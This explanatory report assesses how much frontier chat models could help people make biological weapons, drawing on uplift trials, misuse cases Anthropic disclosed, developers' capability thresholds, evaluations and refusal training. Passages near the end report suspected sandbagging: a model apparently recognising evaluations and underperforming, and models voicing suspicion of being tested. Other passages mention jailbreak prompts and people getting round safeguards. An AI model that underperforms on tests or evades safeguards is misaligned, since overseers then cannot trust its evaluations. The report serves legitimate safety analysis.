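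Better advice from a newer model doesn't necessarily lead to better laboratory results. A researcher who knows where people went wrong and gives that problem to the model has already done part of a novice's job, and nobody has to carry out the model's answer. In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices often scored lower than the models they were using, so some of the improvement in advice may not improve novices' laboratory work.

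Choosing the DNA is also only one step, and Rodriguez and colleagues picked it partly because they expected that models could get it right. Newer models are still unreliable on messier problems, such as adapting a protocol, which Sivakumar and Singhal tested.

The other core tasks would also have limited the gain. Only 14 of the 77 people with models produced the harmless virus, so even if perfect advice had enabled all 14 to complete the DNA task, at most 18 per cent of the group could have finished all three core tasks. That would be a serious increase, nearly three times the internet group's rate, but well short of the 40 per cent the researchers had planned for. Newer models might raise the limit by helping with the virus task too, though nobody has yet measured how much.

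No randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, although Active Site says it intends to repeat its study. A repeat would be more informative if it followed the Los Alamos researchers' recommendation to divide a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. If everyone received a correct plan after making their own, a trial could measure planning and hands-on skill separately, without using notebooks to work out which had failed.

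## Is lack of hands-on skill a lasting barrier, and who gains most?

In the DNA task of the Active Site trial, unworkable plans seem to have stopped more participants with chat models than poor technique did. Better models could correct the plans, but reading better advice isn't enough to learn how to handle equipment. How long a lack of hands-on skill will limit misuse depends on what that skill consists of, which specialists disagree about.

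### The case that tacit knowledge protects

Researchers divide tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Jia and colleagues summarise in their October 2026 post for SecureBio. Weak tacit knowledge is something an expert could put into words but usually doesn't, such as a baker's habit of adding more water to wholemeal flour. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as judging dough by its feel. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. In a bakery, for example, the person at the oven knows how the person at the mixer tends to leave the dough, but neither could write down how the whole bakery works.

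A chat model can supply much of the weak kind of tacit knowledge, but the baker still has to practise. Benchmarks have a similar limit. OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge consists of written questions and answers, so it can only cover knowledge that somebody has put into words.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes is largely about knowledge that is shared within a group and tied to a place. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, lost practical know-how just by moving its work from one site to another. She has not changed her mind since chat models appeared. Digi24, a Romanian news site citing an analysis in the *Guardian*, reports her view that practical experience, which instructions alone cannot convey, was essential to past state programmes. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues likewise doubted that better access to information would be enough by itself.

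Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* applies the argument to single experiments. It quotes Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, as saying that the work is harder than it looks on paper. Much of the difficulty is in troubleshooting, though the article adds that language models are starting to help with it.

### SecureBio's reply

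Jia and colleagues object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take days to learn as well as for skills that take years. They arrange the skills by how long each takes to acquire:

| Kind of skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
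| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, because developing it often takes years of practice and access to mentors. But they argue that sceptics wrongly treat basic skills as a similar barrier, when these are much easier to learn. Beginners, they say, can find plenty of training material, become competent within weeks and still succeed despite a fair number of mistakes. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and some amateurs work in community laboratories or at home.

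The figures show that basic laboratory skill is common. They are weaker evidence of how easily someone could acquire it alone and in secret, because students have equipment, and teachers and classmates who notice when something goes wrong. Suppose a task has 20 operations and a beginner gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ruins everything, the chance of success is 12 per cent (0.9 to the twentieth power). If the beginner notices each mistake and can repeat that operation once, the chance of failing at a given operation falls to 1 per cent and the chance of success in the whole task rises to 82 per cent. So a clumsy person who notices mistakes can do well, but the table lists noticing them among the skills that take longer to learn.

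The learning times are also estimates by scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and experienced people can misjudge beginners. In the Active Site trial, the virologists' forecasts were far too optimistic, while the organisers expected cell culture to be harder for beginners than it was.

The historical evidence is also open to objection. The state programmes failed largely for organisational reasons, so they are a poor measure of how long a person needs to learn laboratory technique. The dispute depends on how much of a harmful project would require basic skill and how much would require judgement, which neither side can settle with a public experiment.

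If Jia and colleagues are right that beginners can learn basic skills in weeks from videos and practice, that doesn't by itself make chat models more dangerous. The models would add little, because people would have learned these skills anyway. It would mean that inexperience never offered as much protection as people thought, and that a lack of motive or materials explains more of why attacks are rare. Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI to a later post.

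Models could save novices more time on judgement than on manual skill. In an invented example, a novice needs ten weeks to learn the manual skills for a project and three years to learn the judgement. A model that halved the time needed for judgement would save 78 weeks, compared with five weeks if it did the same for manual skill. Models' rising scores on written troubleshooting tests suggest that they are improving at some of the judgement involved.

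Lack of practice therefore seems to delay a persistent person with somewhere to work only fairly briefly. Lack of judgement seems to be the bigger obstacle, and better models are more likely to reduce it, though a novice still needs some judgement to recognise which advice to trust.

### Many novices or a few experts?

People who worry most about novices often start from their numbers. The expected number of successful attacks from any group is:

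number of people × share who would try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 million novices and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group would try to cause mass death. On average, 100 novices and 0.1 biologists would try. If a novice's attempt succeeds one time in 100,000 and a biologist's one time in 100, each group has an expected 0.001 successes. If a model then triples the novices' chance of success and doubles the biologists', the expected successes rise to 0.003 for novices and 0.002 for biologists. Novices account for more of the added risk, even though any one of them would still almost certainly fail.

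The calculation fails if some barrier that the model doesn't lower stops every novice, because three times zero is still zero. It also assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want mass death, and that a biologist's attack would do no more damage than a novice's. Nobody has good figures for any of this.

In an essay quoted by Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and might enable experts to cause even greater destruction than before. The article notes that people who want to carry out such attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. A model that supplied the expertise would weaken that protection.

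People with scientific training are rarely implicated in attacks, but there are exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with scientific training. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, though he died before he could be tried.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, is more concerned about people who are already skilled. She thinks AI used in this way amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. According to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report on the same *Guardian* analysis, she considers organisations with skilled scientists and good laboratories the most serious concern today.

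Experts know what to ask and can often tell when an answer is wrong, so they may be able to use a new model's abilities long before novices can. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will learn of the risk too late. But experts also need less help, which weakens this argument. A virologist who would have completed a task anyway may finish it sooner with a model, but the model can't make success much more likely.

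The item response formula used for benchmark questions helps to show how these two effects combine. Suppose that discrimination is 1 and that a model adds two points to everybody's ability. People who start five points below a task's difficulty, one point below it and three points above it would then gain as follows:

| Person | Without a model | With a model | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
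| Novice | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points | 7.1 |
| Partly trained | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 2.7 |
| Expert | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 1.04 |

The novice has the largest relative gain, the partly trained person has the largest gain in percentage points, and the expert gains almost nothing. On a harder task, the expert would be in the partly trained person's position, so some of the disagreement about who gains most may come from people thinking of different tasks. Digi24 reports that people without scientific training would probably try to use existing pathogens and toxins, while highly trained groups might eventually use AI to design new ones.

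People with some training get less attention than they deserve. Someone who has a biology degree or works in a related field may lack only a few specific pieces of knowledge, and can check an answer better than a beginner can. There are also far more such people than specialist virologists. The table is based on the assumption that a model helps everyone by the same amount, but the trials with novices suggest that beginners get less help from a model than it could provide.

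Other scientists doubt that today's chat models make much difference to either group. Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich quoted by Digi24, compares the problem to building a nuclear bomb, where a physics graduate could sketch a design but would have nowhere to get the uranium. He adds that people who have the materials and facilities for a biological weapon would not gain much from AI, so he disagrees with both Lentzos and those who worry about novices. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, also thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biosecurity risk, according to enikos.gr, citing the *New York Times*, but he thinks models built specifically for biological research could change that.

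### What evidence would separate these views

In the written trials, novices gained more as a ratio and biologists gained more in percentage points, so the results fit both views of who gains most. Laboratory studies have tested only novices. No randomised wet-lab trial comparing trained biologists with and without a chat model appears to have been published by mid-2026, so the claim that experts gain more from models in physical work is untested.

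A better study would give the same harmless laboratory tasks to novices, partly trained people and specialists, and randomly give some people in each group access to a model. The tasks would have to vary in difficulty, since specialists can't improve much on ones they nearly always complete. On the harder tasks, the gain should grow with training if models mainly amplify expertise. If models mainly replace expertise, novices and partly trained people should move closer to the specialists.

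Specialists are hard to compare because their experience varies so much. One might need 10 days for a task without a model and 8 with one, while another needs 40 and 32. The model saves each of them a fifth of the time, but if only the slower specialist had it, the model would seem to more than triple the time needed. Researchers could avoid this by having each specialist do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order.

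Repeating the study with successive models would test whether gains among specialists are an early warning of gains among novices. If they are, specialists' results should improve with one generation of models and novices' results with a later one. But even a perfect trial would not show how many people want to cause a pandemic, and the argument from numbers depends on that as much as on skill. Researchers have to look at real cases for evidence about intent.

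### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

The evidence about intent is ambiguous. One project was planned for a military research institute. In another, the researcher asked Claude to keep its descriptions of certain materials vague in progress reports. The scientists had also bypassed the rules that bar people in some countries from using Claude. Each fact warrants investigation, but each could have an innocent explanation. Military institutes also do defensive research, and a scientist in an excluded country has to break the access rules to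 use Claude for any purpose.

Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a researcher used Claude, their conversations could show no sign of bad intent because they would have none.

Outside experts drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's report. In the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the report before publication. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic established. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper, "What we don't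 know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

According to Dnews' Greek report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology. Some researchers thought Anthropic had presented the cases too dramatically. Andersen may be right about the experiments, but the same basic biology can serve a weapons programme. Outsiders can't properly check either interpretation because Anthropic has, with good reason, withheld most of the details.

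Claude's contribution varied from case to case. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical". In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. That could save a scientist a lot of time, but a grant application is not laboratory work, and a scientist able to carry out the project could probably have written one without help. Anthropic had no comparison group, so its statements about uplift are expert judgements rather than measurements.

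Anthropic's classifiers blocked the initial request in one case but did little to stop the work on toxins. The company says this was by design, because it intended the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic reports no injuries or releases. Researchers on one of the virus projects later asked for editorial help with their results, which Anthropic took as a sign that the project had gone beyond a proposal. It does not say that Claude made the laboratory work possible. It presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern want to use its models, not that a biological threat is imminent.

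All five cases support the view that experts are the greater danger, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on where Anthropic looked and what it chose to publish. The company says its report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found. In a separate search of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it identified about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anyone searching state institutions will naturally find scientists. A novice whose first few questions were refused would leave Anthropic much less to report, and one who used another company's model would not appear at all.

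### The ricin investigation in India

The Indian case involves a clearer allegation of harmful intent, but the evidence about AI is thinner. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people with the toxin ricin. According to The Federal's *Ricin terror plot*, the police said the doctor had obtained equipment and started preliminary work. Investigators were still trying to find out whether he had made any ricin.

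India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and charged the three men in May. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports the agency's allegations that the men worked for handlers linked to Islamic State and that the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court had yet tested the charges, and that the agency had not said in its summary whether the preparations had reached an operational stage. Chavda (2026) reported in *અમદાવાદ* that a court refused the doctor bail in August. The judge, who was not ruling on guilt, reasoned that a medical professional must have known how serious ricin is.

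Digi24 reports that the suspects allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to research how to make the toxin, but that it is unclear whether the answers contributed to the alleged attempt. Hindustan Times' account of the agency's statement covers weapons, recruitment and money, and does not mention AI. To show uplift, investigators would have to establish what the men learned from a model, whether they used that information, and whether they could have found it as easily elsewhere. A search history might establish the first of these, but not the other two.

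If the allegations are true, the case shows that someone who wanted to kill many people considered AI worth consulting. It is weak evidence about pandemics, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person. The main suspect is also hard to classify as a novice or an expert, because his medical degree gave him more scientific education than most people have, but not necessarily much laboratory experience.

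### MI5's warning

On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, used his annual speech to warn about AI and biological weapons. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he called this the possible misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight", but said it was "not yet realised". Answering questions afterwards, he said relatively unsophisticated people might gain new abilities if safeguards failed. He named AI creating new pathogens as a separate risk.

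McCallum is most concerned about novices or near-novices, whereas Lentzos worries more about skilled organisations. Their jobs may explain some of the difference. MI5 deals with terrorists who have wanted such weapons for 25 years and, McCallum says, have not found them easy to get. These terrorists already have the motive, so a tool that supplied skill would worry MI5 more than one that made a competent laboratory more productive.

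A year earlier, McCallum had said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and finding targets, but cautioned against alarmism, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. In 2026 he said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he did not say that any had used it to work on a biological weapon. He also announced a centre for assessing threats from AI, whose job is to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

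His warning deserves some weight because he sees intelligence that the public doesn't, but outsiders can't check it for the same reason. It also contains no estimate of how likely an attack is or how much a model would help. The statement that the danger has not yet materialised is in some ways more informative, since the head of a security service has little reason to play down a threat. However, the statement can only cover plots that MI5 knows about.

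The lack of known attacks is also only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Chat models have been in wide use for about four years. If attacks that relied on them happened at random, on average once every ten years, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. If they happened once every hundred years, it would be 96 per cent. Four years without an attack is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, and models have become much more capable during that time.

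## How do developers decide that a model needs extra safeguards?

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before they release it, when nobody can know whether the model would help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base the choice on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The evidence rarely shows clearly whether a model has reached a threshold, so the choice often depends on what the developer does when it is unsure.

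### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-2 model as one that functionally replaces the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons.

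The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds, called High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single threshold for this kind of uplift.

| Threshold | Whose ability must rise | To do what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a known weapon, and deploy it | Stronger safeguards against misuse |
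| Anthropic, CB-2 | People who lack world-leading specialists | Develop a new weapon | Further safeguards, some of which Anthropic has added early |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | Create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process unaided | Safeguards during development as well |
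| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A review of the safeguards before release |

Anthropic and OpenAI both base their lower threshold on people who already have some technical education, so it applies to partly trained people as much as to complete beginners. Google DeepMind's wording depends on expected harm, which in turn depends on how many people would attempt an attack, and nobody knows that number.

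OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help people could get from the tools available in 2021, before chat models were in wide use. The fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting as new tools are released.

Developers can also change a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks companies' policies, describes Anthropic's 2026 rewording of CB-2. The old wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording covers only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among the changes to its policy. On its face, the new wording is harder to meet. A model that halved the time an expert team needed, without replacing anyone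 on it, might have met the old description but wouldn't meet the new one.

### The first activations

Under the rules that preceded CB-1, Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL). Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which included training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and model theft, designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

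Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it then stood, the company could release a model under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic had to add the ASL-3 safeguards. A model past a threshold also needed those safeguards, and Anthropic had to confirm that the model didn't need anything stronger.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. In a statement that Epoch AI quotes, the company explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that the next ones might.

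OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. In the system card, OpenAI treated the product as High in biology, its first release to be treated this way, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its actual threshold to give itself time to prepare.

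The safeguard activations of 2025 show mainly that the available tests could no longer rule out the possibility that these models could help someone make a weapon. They are weak evidence that the models could have done so, because being unable to rule out a danger doesn't mean having found one.

Anthropic's statements have since become firmer. It considered that Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, and by September it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". OpenAI's wording has changed too. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI was "treating" all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High. In November it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold. This may only be a change in drafting, because the November sentence also covers the models' cybersecurity rating.

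| Model | Date | Developer's biological rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Treated as High |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Treated as High, not Critical |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |
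| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | CB-2 not reached |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High |

Astra's "Critical" rating is for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so news reports that call it a "Critical" model can mislead readers about its biological risk.

### How the tests feed one judgment

No developer has published a formula that turns test results into a rating. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations. Four were automatically marked question sets, two needed people to mark them, and three were trials with human participants or red-teaming exercises. Epoch AI could not determine the format of the tenth, a test of creative biology.

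Developers use benchmarks to identify which models need a closer look. Expert red-teamers can then judge whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar question is sound and whether it would matter. Finally, the developer has to weigh conflicting evidence, such as a high benchmark score and a trial in which every plan had a fatal flaw.

Anthropic's latest decision on CB-2 depended on a judgment of this kind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth metals. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports written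 with Claude Opus 5.5.

If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work about seven times as fast. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The company concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising what was important or original.

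CB-2 now requires a model to replace rare experts, so poor judgment is strong evidence that the model has not reached CB-2. Under the old wording, which was about helping teams with expert support, the gain in speed would arguably have mattered more. The 15-day estimate is also only the graders' opinion, and it may have risen because the teams attempted more ambitious work.

OpenAI separates its evidence more formally. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists one group of tests for High, another for Critical, and a third of "informational" assessments. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. OpenAI kept the rating at High, but it has started to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology, by working out four representative scenarios in detail.

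The informational group includes a new kind of red-teaming. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas, and found that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats. The result is reassuring about that kind of attacker, but less informative about a specialist who would ask precise questions and press the model when its answers were weak.

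### Vague thresholds

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" give developers a lot of freedom in deciding whether a model meets a threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic never says how high a score would have changed that decision. He thinks that such decisions are mostly sensible, but that the company makes them intuitively after collecting the data.

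Setting a risk threshold in advance helps only if readers can interpret it. In the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Epoch AI noticed that people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would be 125 per cent. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100 per cent, but Anthropic had not published the range.

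Some tests have no threshold yet. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete. The project used harmless organisms and would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. This task is close to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that covers a model working without people, but OpenAI says it does not know what result would be concerning.

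Another objection is that developers define risk in relative terms. *Responsible Scaling*, an early analysis of Anthropic's policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticised a tentative threshold that compared the risk of misuse with AI to the risk without it. If a model doubles a yearly chance of attack of one in a thousand, it adds one attack every thousand years on average, but if it doubles a chance of one in ten, it adds one every ten years. A threshold based on the ratio would count both increases as equal, though an absolute threshold would require an estimate of the original risk, which nobody has.

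### Can developers judge themselves?

The incentive to understate a danger affects the final decision as well as the tests. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which concerned an earlier version of the policy, one participant objected that the decision lay with a chief executive who had a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model had not crossed a threshold. This limits the chief executive's role, but one who wants to release a model can still approve a weak report.

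OpenAI has added two layers of review, neither by an outside body. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a Safety Advisory Group that may review the company's decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee them.

Commercial pressure may grow as the companies sell shares to the public, but a listing also gives a company a reason to be frank, because it can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk from investors. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, quotes the filing as stating that the company's most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to develop biological weapons. According to the filing, safeguards against this are imperfect and people have got round them.

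Anthropic also now loses fairly little by admitting that a model has reached CB-1, because it can still release the model. The admission is therefore a weaker test of its honesty than a finding that would block a release entirely. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. When Fable blocks a biology request, another model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

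### Results that support either conclusion

Evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra produced different results. OpenAI's tests showed little change, while the independent evaluator SecureBio reported both gains and losses in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points above GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse in molecular biology. Sequitur Research found large improvements.

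One explanation is that the model had improved at some tasks and not at others. Mowshowitz suspects instead that it recognised the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's models raise the same problem. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic admits that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

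When evidence is missing, the decision depends on whether a developer has to show that a model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't. The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement push verdicts towards "not crossed", because nobody can run the test that would show a model had crossed. This objection applies more to CB-2 than to the 2025 decision on Opus 4, when missing evidence led Anthropic to add safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had already built for Fable 5. Applied strictly, the 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to show that the model was well below the threshold.

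Anthropic can reply that the verdict made less practical difference than it seems. When it released Fable 5, it added safeguards against both kinds of threat, even though it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. Gentic.news would prefer intermediate warning levels, so that partial evidence leads to some action before a developer has to announce that a model has crossed the threshold.

### The case for acting before proof

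Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, so a developer that waited for proof would never act in time. Adding unnecessary safeguards is also a much less costly mistake than leaving out necessary ones. Suppose extra safeguards cost £50 million a year in blocked research and lost business, and would prevent an expected £10 billion of harm a year if the model had crossed the threshold. They are then worth having whenever the chance that it has crossed is above 0.5 per cent (£50 million divided by £10 billion).

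The figures are invented. Someone who expected the harm to be £100 million would act only if the chance of it were at least 50 per cent. Epoch AI doubted the strength of the evidence on Opus 4 but found Anthropic's decision largely justified.

If developers add safeguards as a precaution whenever they can't rule out that a model needs them, almost every capable model will qualify, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. Developers then need the higher threshold to identify the next change in risk, so the vagueness of CB-2 and Critical matters more now than it did in 2025.

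### What outside evaluators add

Epoch AI suggests that third-party tests may be more trustworthy than a developer's own, but it noted in 2025 that outsiders often couldn't examine models before release. Access has improved since then. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra found a fault that OpenAI corrected before the public release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. One of its tests measures how often a model refuses a particular kind of dangerous request. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of the time, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every request. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. The fault was in a second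 layer of protection, since the versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout.

SecureBio chose its own methods, but OpenAI decided when to give it access and made the final decision on release. OpenAI received the final report only four days before launch. Three weeks is long enough to run benchmarks and expert reviews, but not to run a laboratory trial with novices.

Funding can also limit independence. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies could provide two-thirds of the total.

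### What the law requires

Until recently all of this was voluntary. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, define levels of risk in advance, and normally use independent evaluators.

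California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow what they have published. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, developers must also summarise their assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

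None of these laws specifies how much biological uplift is too much. A company could probably comply with California's law by publishing a lax threshold and keeping to it. The European Commission could demand more, because the AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk as well as describe how they measure it.

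## How do refusal training and classifiers work against this risk?

Developers who decide that a model needs stronger safeguards usually add classifiers to its existing refusal training. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a classifier can block an answer when the model fails to decline. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without classifiers, blocked only 14 per cent of 10,000 prompts designed to get round its training.

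### Training a model to decline

A language model trained only to predict text may answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal, until it tends to respond as the samples do. This is called supervised fine-tuning. In its description of GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) lists it among its traditional methods, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training.

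Preference training helps with the many requests that no sample covers. Reviewers compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate program learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. In a common version, the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If a refusal scores two points more than a helpful answer, the program predicts that reviewers will choose the refusal 88 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the model to write answers that score well. Reviewers would want a refusal for a request to plan an attack and a full answer to a question about how vaccines work, so the model has to learn from many such choices which requests to refuse.

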